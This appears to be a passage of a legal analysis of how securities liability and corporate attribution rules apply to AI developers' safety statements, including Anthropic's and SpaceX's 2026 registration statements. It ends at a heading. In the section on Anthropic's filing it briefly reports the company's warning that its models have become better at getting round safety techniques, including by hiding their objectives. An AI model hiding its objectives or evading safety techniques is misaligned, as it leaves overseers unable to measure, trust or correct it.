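Since the 1930s, companies that sell shares to the American public have had to check their claims or leave them out. Before an offering, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes its business, finances and risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if that statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect. Courts have since worked out in some detail how much checking they expect from the people responsible for it. A court interpreting the state AI statutes could use these decisions only as analogies, but section 11 now applies directly to some AI developers, because Anthropic and the parent company of xAI went public in 2026.

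### Section 11

The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets investors sue everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, the underwriters (the banks that sell the securities) and any expert who vouched for part of the document. Investors do not have to prove that anyone lied or was careless. Fraud claims under a different rule can also cover statements made elsewhere, but they require proof of scienter, a guilty state of mind.

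The issuer, the company selling the securities, cannot defend itself by proving that it took care. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the US Supreme Court called the issuer's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Everyone else on the list has a due-diligence defence, and what they must prove depends on who vouched for the false statement.

For most of the document, a director must prove that he made a reasonable investigation, and that he then believed the statements were true and had reasonable grounds to believe it. For parts that an expert has vouched for, such as audited accounts, he needs to prove only that he did not believe the statements were untrue and had no reasonable grounds to believe they were. A director who never looked into a subject would therefore fail the first test but could pass the second. Under the U.S. Code, reasonableness means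 the care of "a prudent man in the management of his own property".

Few people count as experts. An expert must belong to a profession that gives authority to their statements, and the registration statement must name them, with their consent, as having prepared or certified part of it. An accounting firm that audits the annual accounts qualifies, but the lawyers who draft the rest of the document do not.

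### Escott v. BarChris

BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold $3.5 million of debentures, a type of bond, in May 1961 and sought protection from its creditors 17 months later. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* (1968), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York examined the conduct of each person responsible for the registration statement. BarChris had reported a $6.9 million backlog of orders, but the correct figure was about $2.4 million. It claimed to have repaid loans from its officers but still owed them $386,615. It also said it would spend the money from the debentures on expansion and working capital, then used more than 60% of it to pay overdue debts.

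The managers had the weakest defences. Russo, who ran the business, had compiled the list of jobs behind the backlog figure and knew their true status. Vitolo and Pugliese, the founders, had little education and may not have read the document. Judge Edward McLean held that a director who signs is liable whether or not he reads or understands what he signs. Trilling, the controller, may have missed several errors but must have known of others, such as the year-end cash balance that Russo had improved by borrowing temporarily.

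Kircher, the treasurer, argued that he had never worked on a registration statement before, had answered every question truthfully, and could not be blamed if the lawyers and auditors had failed to ask the right ones. McLean found that Kircher had withheld information, but added that full answers would not have been enough, since Kircher knew facts that contradicted the document. Kircher could not even rely on the auditors for the audited figures, because he had reason to believe some of those figures were wrong. An evaluation manager who signed a safety report knowing that the search tool had crashed during a test would be in the same position if he later said that nobody had asked him about crashes.

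Two of the directors were lawyers. Birnbaum, the company's young in-house counsel, probably did not know about many of the errors, but he investigated nothing and relied on others to get the document right. Grant, whose firm acted for BarChris, had drafted the registration statement and honestly believed it was true. He knew that nobody had written up the minutes of several executive committee meetings. Kircher told him that the meetings had been routine, and Grant did not ask to see Kircher's notes. The notes would have shown him that BarChris was building, or about to build, twelve alleys for which it had no contracts, and that the committee had discussed customers who were behind on their payments.

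Grant argued that a lawyer is entitled to believe his client. McLean replied that this was a matter of degree. Expecting a lawyer to carry out an audit would be unreasonable, but he should check what is easy to verify, since "even honest clients can make mistakes". The way to catch those mistakes was to compare what people said with the original written record.

Auslander, a banker, joined the board about a month before the offering. He got credit reports on BarChris, asked its banks about the company and received reassuring answers from its managers. He then signed pages for a registration statement that he had not read properly. Rose, another new director, did much the same. Both could rely on the auditors for the audited figures, but their defense failed for the rest of the statement because a prudent man would not act on an important matter solely on the word of people he barely knew.

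The underwriters and auditors did not sign, but they also had to prove they had been diligent. The underwriters' lawyers asked BarChris's managers good questions about orders, loans and late-paying customers, then accepted the answers without looking at the records that contradicted them. McLean held that underwriters add no protection for investors if they merely pass on what management tells them. The auditors, Peat Marwick, had a sound written programme for checking whether anything had changed since their audit. Berardi, the accountant who carried it out, spent 20½ hours on it, skipped some steps and "did nothing to verify" the answers he was given. McLean judged him by the standards of his profession and found that he had not met them.

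It was reasonable to start by asking management in each of these cases. That was not enough because the managers either were the source of the false statements or had an interest in the offering going ahead, and because documents that would have exposed the errors were readily available. For a safety report, the equivalent documents are the test logs, testers' messages about the results, and earlier drafts of the conclusion.

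LexPlug's *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation*, a summary for law students, describes the standard as a sliding scale that demands the most of insiders. It also says outside directors must make their own independent investigation, which is more than later law requires. In *Weinberger v. Jackson* (1990), a federal court in California held that an outside director could rely on management's reasonable representations. He had regularly attended board meetings, knew the company's products and had discussed the offering with its managers. SEC Rule 176 also lists reasonable reliance on officers and employees who should know the facts as a relevant circumstance. An outside director of an AI company would probably not have to read test logs, but would need to know enough about the testing to notice an answer that made no sense.

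### WorldCom and red flags

The lighter duty for experts' work has a limit, which became important after WorldCom, an American telephone company, collapsed. WorldCom sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001 using accounts that understated how much it paid other companies to carry its calls. Arthur Andersen had audited the annual accounts, so the underwriters argued that they were entitled to trust them. According to LSD.Law, a site that publishes case summaries, they also argued that managers had hidden the fraud too well for any amount of diligence to uncover it. That second argument fits section 11 poorly, because an underwriter must prove that it reasonably investigated the unaudited parts, whatever the investigation would have found, and Boots lost a similar argument about its untested pencils.

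Judge Denise Cote largely refused to rule for the underwriters without a trial in *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004). She held that an underwriter may not rely blindly on an audit when red flags cast doubt on it. Investors argued that one red flag was that WorldCom reported spending a noticeably smaller share of its revenue on carrying calls than AT&T or Sprint did. The underwriters replied that this information was public and that few people had found it alarming. Cote left a jury to decide whether the gap should have led a careful underwriter to ask questions.

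Cote also limited what counts as an expert's work. Andersen had audited the annual accounts but had only reviewed the figures for the first quarter of 2001, and it gave the underwriters a "comfort letter" about them. The underwriters' defences depended partly on whether they could rely on that letter (Proskauer, 2005). Cote held that the letter did not give the quarterly figures the status of audited ones, so the underwriters had to prove that they had investigated those figures.

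Bert Roberts, a former WorldCom chairman, made a similar argument about relying on experts. According to Quimbee's *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, the investors accepted that he did not know the accounts were false but said he had ignored red flags. Cote refused to dismiss the claim against him in 2005. The underwriters settled before trial, so no jury decided which red flags were serious enough.

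An AI developer might see a similar red flag if its model scored far lower on a biological-weapons test than rival models that did equally well on ordinary biology questions. The low score could be genuine, perhaps because the company had removed dangerous material from the training data, but the model could also have refused to answer, or the software could have been faulty. A director who knew about the gap could not reasonably sign off on the result without asking which explanation was correct. Public criticism can also be a red flag, including the doubts that the evaluation group METR has raised about Anthropic's risk reports.

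### Omnicare and statements of opinion

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), sincerity alone does not protect a statement of opinion from liability. This matters to AI developers because many safety statements are opinions, such as "We believe the risk is low," that have no obvious test of truth.

Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in a 2005 registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and other healthcare companies complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken illegal payments from manufacturers. Two pension funds that had bought shares then sued under section 11. An appeals court let them proceed on the theory that Omnicare could be liable if its opinion was wrong, even if it had believed it.

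Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, dealt separately with the two ways of breaching section 11. One is to make an untrue statement of material fact. A sincere opinion does not do this even if it proves wrong, because the only fact it directly asserts is that the speaker holds it. But an opinion can be an untrue statement if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false fact. Kagan's example of the second was a company that says it believes its televisions have the best picture *because* it uses a technology its competitors lack. If the competitors have the same technology, the statement is false even if the company sincerely believes its picture is the best.

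The other way is to leave out a material fact that readers need to avoid being misled, and here sincerity is no defence. Investors may reasonably take an opinion in a formal filing to imply something about how the company reached it. Morgan Lewis' *Omnicare Decision Clarifies Grounds for Section 11 Liability* reproduces Kagan's example, "We believe our conduct is lawful." This sentence could mislead if the company had never consulted a lawyer, if its lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it knew that the federal government disagreed.

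Kagan also set limits on this liability. Investors do not expect every fact a company knows to support its opinion, so a company need not disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved. Courts must read the opinion with the surrounding text, including any caveats and conflicting information. An investor also cannot simply allege that a company had no basis for its view. According to Berman Tabacco's *Supreme Court Holds That Statements of Opinion May Support Claims of Liability*, the investor must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge whose omission made the opinion misleading.

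The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. The lower courts were to consider, among other things, the funds' allegation that a lawyer had warned Omnicare about one of its contracts. Whether that warning mattered would depend on the lawyer's status, what else Omnicare knew, and whether the caveats in the filing were enough.

Suppose a developer writes in a registration statement, "We believe the risk of our models contributing to a catastrophe is low." The developer believes this but has left something out.

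| What the developer left out | Would the omission make the sentence misleading? |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the models for help with cyberattacks | Almost certainly, if cyberattacks are among the catastrophes readers would have in mind |
| The team tested an earlier, weaker version of the main model | Probably, unless someone had checked that the difference was unimportant |
| The biologists the company consulted thought the risk was high | Probably, as with lawyers who advised the opposite |
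| Novices in the main biological test had only half an hour with the model | Probably, if the opinion depends heavily on that test |
| One junior tester objected, and six senior colleagues examined the objection and disagreed | Probably not |

These answers could change if the developer published the missing fact near the statement. Adding "we have not yet tested for cyberattacks" after a sentence about low risk would make the claim weaker but much safer. Boilerplate, such as a warning that all evaluations have limitations, would help less because readers would not learn from it that one danger went untested.

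Developers could support their argument that the state AI laws require only a reasonable statement, not a reasonable investigation, by pointing out that section 11 expressly requires an investigation and the state laws do not. Kagan's reasoning in *Omnicare* favours the state, because an opinion that implies serious testing is itself misleading if nobody did the testing. But her reasoning depends on what readers expect from a formal filing, which she contrasted with the off-the-cuff judgments people make in daily life. A court would probably expect less testing behind an executive's remark in an interview than behind a sentence in a system card.

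### Anthropic's registration statement

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, includes statements about safety. Anthropic says that its public benefit corporation structure is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, and that it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to help ensure responsible management. The trust can generally appoint a majority of the authorised directors. The same cover discloses that a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An investor who claimed that the reference to the trust was misleading would have to address that disclosure.

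Anthropic was blunter about danger in its risk factors. It said its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also said its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. If Anthropic published this report's sample sentence about biological weapons for one of those models, a lawyer would compare it with that risk factor.

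Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that misbehaviour by these models could undermine that work. Anthropic added that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". In a 2021 case about Google's parent, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. If Anthropic had already recorded such a decline when the filing took effect, "may" would be hard to defend. Anthropic avoids this problem in its sentence about safeguards by stating that people have circumvented them.

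Commentators disagree about whether the warnings are strong enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The press noted that about 90 of some 300 pages concern risk, but many of those pages cover ordinary business problems, so the count proves little. Mowshowitz's complaint is mostly about tone, whereas an investor suing under section 11 would have to identify a material fact that Anthropic left out or got wrong.

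Before the offering, Anthropic twice revised its statement about a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared this determination with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. In the card, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner concluded that both statements could be true, because one concerns a single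 model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

The comparison still shows why a reviewer should read a safety report and a securities filing together, and why it is useful to state the basis for a conclusion. Without that basis, the two documents would seem to contradict each other. Federal law protects some predictions from private lawsuits if a company labels them as predictions and adds meaningful warnings, but the protection does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore cannot use it for what the registration statement says about future models, although courts may take specific warnings into account.

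### Who could use the defence

The SEC declared the registration statement effective on November 18, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it priced the shares at $83. Under section 11, courts judge the document, and each defendant's belief in it, as of the moment it takes effect, so a director who had checked the October version would have needed to ask what had changed since.

Anthropic itself could not defend a false safety statement by proving it had investigated carefully. It could argue only that the statement was true or immaterial, that the buyer knew the truth, or that something else caused the fall in the share price. It would be better off under California's SB 53, whose exception for honest and reasonable statements covers developers. The offering comprised 1.127 billion shares, including those of selling stockholders (Anthropic, 2026), so buyers paid about $93.5 billion. That is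 the theoretical ceiling on damages, though actual losses would depend on how far the false statement lowered the share price. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

The directors, signing officers and underwriters could all use the due-diligence defence. The directors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, and the underwriters include Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Under *BarChris*, an executive who works closely with the models would find the defence harder to prove than an outside director. None of them could cite the SEC's approval, because the cover states that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy.

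Directors and banks could use the lighter test for an outside evaluator's findings only if the registration statement named the evaluator as an expert, with its consent. No court is known to have decided whether testing AI models is a profession that "gives authority" to a statement, as section 11 requires. For safety claims written by the company, directors and banks would need to show that they had actually investigated. The company's financial auditor would not be liable for those claims.

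Employees who ran the evaluations do not need the defence unless they signed the document or sit on the board. As a result, a director who has never seen a test log can be liable to investors under section 11 even though the employees who know most about the tests may not be. Some companies try to address this by having those employees sign internal certificates. Appointing directors does not by itself put the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust on section 11's list, though a separate provision can make people who control a liable company liable too.

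Not every buyer could sue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a combined total, which implies that the private placement raised about $26 billion. Companies do not register private placements, so those investors would have to rely on other laws. People who later buy shares on the stock market must show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023).

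### Other developers

SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 20. It began trading on June 12 after raising $75 billion, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). The filing covers xAI's chatbot, Grok, so section 11 applies to any safety statement it contains about Grok. Three days before trading began, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued both companies in California, alleging that xAI had dismissed him for raising safety concerns, including that Grok could spread information about weapons of mass destruction, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reported. The allegations are unproven, but a lawsuit like this is a red flag. An underwriter who learned of it before the registration statement took effect would have had reason to compare Kim's account with the filing's safety claims.

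OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. In early December, its listing was still a possibility. Section 11 applies only once a registration statement takes effect, so the draft creates no liability under that section, and OpenAI's directors and underwriters still have time to check the company's safety claims.

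Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, has been public since 2004, and listed companies often raise money through shelf offerings. They register securities in advance and sell them later, sometimes completing a sale within a day. The registration statement typically incorporates the company's annual report, so safety statements in that report can become subject to section 11 too. *Outside Director Liability for Shelf Offerings* (2009) notes that these sales leave much less time for due diligence than an initial public offering. Directors who wait until the sale to ask how the company tested its models are unlikely to get a proper answer, so they need to ask before approving the annual report.

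## Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

Suppose the search tool crashes halfway through a biological-weapons test. The evaluator notices, but the executive who approves the safety report never hears about it. The company then publishes its statement that the model gives novices no meaningful help. Whether the company knew of the crash depends on attribution, the legal step of treating a person's act or knowledge as the company's.

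If the evaluator's knowledge counts as the company's, the company published a conclusion that it knew rested on a broken test, and it can hardly claim good faith. If only the executive's knowledge counts, the company was honest, and the dispute is about whether the executive should have found out. The AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois do not settle the question. Courts and legislatures in Britain and the United States have given very different answers to similar questions.

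### The directing-mind rule

A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018) traces the narrowest British rule to *Lennard's Carrying Company* (1915), in which a ship ran aground after its engines failed because of poor maintenance. The company that owned the ship would not have to pay for the lost cargo if the loss happened without its "actual fault or privity". Viscount Haldane looked for fault in the person who was the company's "directing mind and will", and later judges turned his phrase into a general test for when a company has a guilty mind.

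In *Tesco v Nattrass*, the House of Lords limited the test to people near the top of the company, so the Northwich shop manager did not count as Tesco. Someone below the board could qualify only if the directors had delegated part of their powers to that person, with full discretion to act without instructions, and few employees of a large company have that much discretion.

A 2011 case about a paper mill shows how much liability a company could escape under this rule. St Regis Paper had to keep pollution records, and Mr Steer, the mill's technical manager, made false entries in them. The trial judge thought Steer's control of operations was enough to make the company guilty of intentionally falsifying the records. The Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed those convictions. Its judgment, published by The National Archives, restated the "conventional approach", under which a company commits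 an offence requiring a guilty mind only if its controlling officers did the forbidden act with that state of mind. Steer was not a controlling officer because he took orders from others.

Even a chief executive could fall outside the rule. In 2018 the High Court refused to revive fraud charges against Barclays over its fundraising in 2008. It held that the bank's chief executive and finance director could not have been its directing mind for those deals, because the board had kept the final say. (None of the executives who stood trial was convicted.)

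### Meridian and the cashier at Tesco

The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v The Securities Commission Co* (1995). Koo, the chief investment officer of the fund manager Meridian, used its clients' money to help a group of businessmen buy 49% of a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required anyone with a stake of 5% or more to disclose it as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they had it. Meridian did not disclose its stake, and its board did not know about the purchase.

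Lord Hoffmann began from the point that "there is in fact no such thing as the company as such", only rules about whose acts count as its acts. A court should first look at the company's constitution and at company law, which usually treat a board decision as the company's decision. It should then apply the ordinary rules on agents and employees. If a statute is aimed at the company itself and neither set of rules fits, the court must use the statute's wording and purpose to decide whose act or knowledge was meant to count as the company's.

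The New Zealand law was meant to let the market know quickly who was buying shares. Hoffmann concluded that the knowledge of whoever bought the shares with the company's authority counted as the company's, so Meridian knew what Koo knew. If only the board's knowledge had mattered, a company could have avoided the duty if its directors paid little attention to their investment managers. He did not think every employee's acts or knowledge would count as the company's under every law. If an employee with permission to drive a lorry kills someone by driving recklessly, the company is not automatically guilty of manslaughter.

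English judges had already reached a similar result for a much more junior employee. In *Tesco Stores Ltd v Brent London Borough Council* (1993), a cashier had sold an 18-rated video to an underage customer. Tesco had a defence if it neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to believe that the customer was under 18. It argued that its directors could have known nothing about him, but the same would have been true of every sale in every shop. The court held that the cashier's knowledge counted as Tesco's.

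Tesco won a 1971 case about a shop manager and lost a 1993 case about a cashier because the courts were deciding different questions. The first was whether the company had a proper system, which was senior management's responsibility. The second was what the seller could see about one customer, and only the cashier saw the customer. A safety statement raises both kinds of question, because senior management decides how the company checks its tests, but the evaluators may be the only people who know that a particular test broke down.

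But *Meridian* did not replace the directing-mind rule everywhere. In the paper-mill decision 16 years later, the Court of Appeal found nothing in the pollution rules to justify a wider test for an offence that requires intention.

### Britain's senior-manager rule

Parliament has since made it much easier to convict companies. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the directing-mind rule for economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, from December 26, 2023. On June 29, 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that reform with one that covers all offences. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too.

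A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to organise "the whole or a substantial part" of the company's activities, or in organising them. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, this depends on a person's real influence rather than their job title. A head of safety who decides which tests a model must pass before release would probably qualify at a company whose main business is building models, but an evaluator who runs one of those tests would not.

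Unlike the offence of failing to prevent fraud, section 250 contains no defence for a company with good procedures. It also requires the senior manager to commit an offence, so knowledge alone is not enough. If a head of safety commits fraud by assuring a British customer that the crashed test went well, the company is guilty too. If she knows about the crash but has no part in the false assurance, section 250 will usually not apply.

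The 2026 extension adds little for fraud, which the 2023 Act already covered. It matters more for other offences of dishonesty or recklessness, such as knowingly giving false information to Ofcom, the online safety regulator, in response to a formal demand. An American developer can also be liable, unless all the conduct took place abroad and the company would not have been guilty had it done the same things itself.

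### Imputation in the United States

American civil law can count the knowledge of much more junior employees. Under the general law of agency, courts impute an employee's knowledge to the company if it is material to the employee's duties. California's Civil Code treats a principal as knowing whatever its agent knows and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on. An evaluator whose job includes reporting faults ought to report a crash, so the company is treated as knowing about it even if she forgot to report it. A recruiter who overheard the same news at lunch would have no such duty, so the company would not be treated as knowing merely because he did.

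Courts make an exception for an employee who acts against the company, but only if the employee acted entirely for their own purposes or someone else's. New York's highest court confirmed in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010) that the employee must have *totally* abandoned the company's interests, and that a fraud that benefits the company does not qualify.

This exception would rarely help an AI developer. An evaluator who deletes evidence of a crash so that the model launches on time and he gets his bonus is acting partly for himself, but the company also benefits from the launch. The exception might cover an evaluator whom a competitor has bribed to fake a result and then expose it. Even then, agency law can impute the evaluator's knowledge to the company where this is needed to protect an outsider who dealt with the company in good faith.

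Courts elsewhere have also kept such exceptions narrow. Lim's *Attribution and the Fraud Exception* discusses a Hong Kong company whose directors fraudulently inflated its profits, causing it to overpay tax. After the company became insolvent, it sought a refund. The Court of Final Appeal attributed the directors' fraud to the company and refused, even though the fraud had cost the company money. Section 250 can be similarly harsh in Britain. Osborne Clarke notes that a company may be liable even when it is the victim of its senior manager's offence.

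Securities fraud is different because investors or the SEC must prove scienter, meaning intent or severe recklessness, and many federal courts look for that state of mind in someone connected with the statement. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), investors sued over claims about how well a company's surgical gowns protected doctors from infection. They alleged that several employees knew the gowns had failed tests. The federal appeals court that covers New York dismissed the case because the investors had not adequately linked those employees to the public claims. Under that approach, a company does not have scienter just because an evaluator who had no role in the safety report knew about a crash.

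### SEC v. SolarWinds

The fullest American comparison for a safety statement is a dispute about computer security at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software thousands of businesses and government agencies used to manage their networks. From 2017, its website carried a "Security Statement" describing its precautions, including strong passwords and tight limits on access to its systems. Hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, later hid malicious code in the company's software updates. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020.

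The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that the Security Statement contradicted what staff were telling one another. In internal presentations, staff described access to critical systems as inappropriate and the company's most important assets as very vulnerable. Many employees allegedly had administrator rights they did not need, and the password for one server was "solarwinds123".

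In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal district court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement continue. He focused on the descriptions of access controls and passwords, which were specific enough for a reader to rely on and which the alleged facts flatly contradicted. The page could support a fraud claim even though SolarWinds had written it for customers, because investors could read it too.

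| What the SEC challenged | Result in July 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement | Continued | It made specific claims about access and passwords that the alleged internal evidence contradicted |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | General praise for the company's security was too vague to mislead a reasonable investor |
| Warnings about cyberattacks in earlier SEC filings | Dismissed | They disclosed the risk in sufficiently stark terms |
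| The first filings about the attack | Dismissed | They were not misleading given what SolarWinds knew so soon after discovering it |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law on these controls concerns financial accounting, not cybersecurity in general |
| Procedures for deciding what to disclose | Dismissed | SolarWinds had a system, and mistakes in classifying incidents did not show that the system was deficient |

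The SEC alleged that Brown had approved the Security Statement and sent it to customers while receiving, and sometimes presenting, evidence that it was wrong. Engelmayer found these allegations enough to plead that Brown was at least reckless, and attributed his scienter to SolarWinds. The SEC did not have to show that the chief executive or the board knew the statement was wrong. Messages from more junior staff helped to show that the problems were real and well known inside the company, but the claim did not depend on attributing those employees' state of mind to SolarWinds.

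Brown was in a similar position to a head of safety who approves a system card while reading testers' complaints about the evaluations. The ruling would be a useful but modest precedent against a developer whose head of safety did this. Engelmayer had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, and the SEC never proved them at trial. He also applied a fraud standard that is harder to meet than the standard in the state AI laws.

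The case then ended without a verdict. The law firm Freshfields reports that the parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and that the SEC appointed a new enforcement director in September. On November 20, the SEC and both defendants asked to end the case for good. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed the decision to its "discretion" and said it did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Sivesind (2025), in *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC*, reports that SolarWinds called the outcome a "vindication". The outcome ended the threat of liability, but the SEC did not concede that the Security Statement was accurate, and other courts can still follow Engelmayer's reasoning.

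### Four people in one lab

Suppose only one of four people knows about the crashed search tool: the junior evaluator who ran the test, the head of safety who approved the report, a contractor hired to run part of the test under the evaluation team's direction, or the chief executive. The table shows whether that person's knowledge would count as the company's. The directing-mind and senior-manager columns concern British criminal law, and the senior-manager rule applies only if the person has also committed an offence.

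| Who knew | Directing mind | *Meridian* and *Brent* | Senior manager | Ordinary US imputation | US securities fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior evaluator | No | Probably | No | Yes, if reporting faults was part of the job | Only if linked to the statement |
| Head of safety | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, having approved the report |
| Contractor | No | Possibly | Very unlikely | Yes, if acting as the company's agent | Only if linked to the statement |
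| Chief executive | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

The rules differ most on whether a junior evaluator's knowledge counts as the company's, though the junior evaluator is the person most likely to know that a report is misleading. Whether a contractor's knowledge counts depends less on the label in the contract than on how the contractor works. Someone who follows the team's instructions and reports to it every day looks like an agent, whereas a firm that designs and runs its own study usually does not.

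### Which rule fits a ban on misleading safety statements?

Developers have reasonable arguments for a narrow rule. Good faith is a matter of honesty, and it seems odd to call a company dishonest when everyone who wrote and approved a statement believed it. A large developer may also have hundreds of people working on evaluations. After an accident, an Attorney General with access to their messages could probably find someone who had expected serious harm.

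California's Civil Code allows punitive damages against a company for an employee's fraud only if an officer, director or "managing agent" was personally involved, for example by committing or approving it. SB 53's penalty is also a punishment, so a developer could argue that the same limit should apply.

The argument about stray messages is weaker than it looks, because a tester who writes "I don't trust these numbers" has given the company a reason to check them but has not established that they are wrong. The comparison with punitive damages can also work against developers, because California's legislators know how to limit liability to the acts of senior people and SB 53 contains no such limit. If they assumed that ordinary agency law would apply, the evaluator's knowledge would count as the company's.

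The AI laws' emphasis on accurate disclosure also favours a broad rule, because people far below the board hold most of the evidence. Under a narrow rule, a developer could protect itself by adding a layer of managers between its testers and whoever signs the report. An English court saw the same danger in *Information Commissioner v Islington London Borough Council* (2002). The council had kept using personal data after its registration expired, and argued that the officers using the data had not known about the lapse. The court replied that if this were a defence, no large organisation could be prosecuted under the data protection law then in force.

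A narrow rule would give developers limited protection. If an executive approves a report without asking whether the test worked, the statement fails the reasonableness condition even if the evaluator's knowledge doesn't count. SB 53 also requires large developers to let certain safety staff report dangers internally and anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, so an executive who has received such a report can't claim ignorance of it.

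The choice of rule therefore matters most when a company did ask and an employee lied. Suppose the evaluator deletes the record of the crash, forges a clean log and tells two reviewers that everything worked. Ordinary imputation would make the company responsible for what she knew, however good its checks were. The exception for honest and reasonable mistakes would then protect little, because one lying employee could always defeat it.

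The best rule would start from *Meridian* and count the knowledge of the people whose work the company invites readers to trust. A sentence beginning "in our tests" rests on the work of the people who ran the tests, checked the results, wrote them up and approved the wording. The company should be treated as knowing what any of them knew, including junior evaluators and contractors working as part of the team, but not what an uninvolved employee, such as a recruiter, happened to overhear.

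A company should still be able to escape liability if it proves that an employee deliberately hid the fault and that reasonable checks would not have exposed it. Hoffmann's approach allows this because it fits the rule of attribution to the statute, and these statutes excuse reasonable mistakes. American courts would have to depart from ordinary imputation to allow this defence, and they may refuse. The defence could protect a company whose employee forged the log, but if the evaluator recorded the crash where she was supposed to and nobody looked, the company would still count as having known about it.

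## What if no single person knew that the statement was wrong?

Attribution treats one person's knowledge as the company's, so it requires at least one person who knew the statement was wrong, and sometimes no one did. Suppose an engineer at an AI company knows that the search tool was down on Tuesday afternoon but considers it a routine outage. An evaluator knows that half the novices in the biological-weapons study had their sessions that afternoon, but doesn't know the tool was down, because the model answered them from memory. A third employee, who knows neither fact, writes that the model gave novices no meaningful help. No one has both facts, which together would show that half the study was worthless.

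If a court combines the two facts, the company counts as having known that its study had failed and can hardly claim good faith. If the court considers them separately, everyone was honest, and liability depends on whether the statement was reasonable. American courts have argued for decades about whether to combine facts in this way, mostly in cases about fraud and other deliberate wrongdoing.

### United States v. Bank of New England

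The best-known decision in favour of combining employees' knowledge is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch of the bank. Each time, he handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with the total. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and made it a crime to wilfully fail to report them. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

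The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that the bank knew about its duty. One employee's knowledge was enough if it came within the scope of that person's job. It was also enough if several employees each knew part of the requirement and together knew all of it, because "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know".

The jury could find the failure wilful only if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference"; knowledge alone was not enough. The judge told jurors to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff of the law, how it had checked that they followed it, and how it had responded to information it received.

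The bank objected that these instructions let a jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the conviction. It reasoned that large companies divide their work into small parts, and that a company cannot claim innocence on the ground that no individual put the parts together.

But the evidence against the bank did not depend on combining what different employees knew. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury acquitted Murphy of aiding the offence, but the First Circuit still relied on this testimony when it found enough evidence that the bank had acted wilfully.

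### Knowledge and intent

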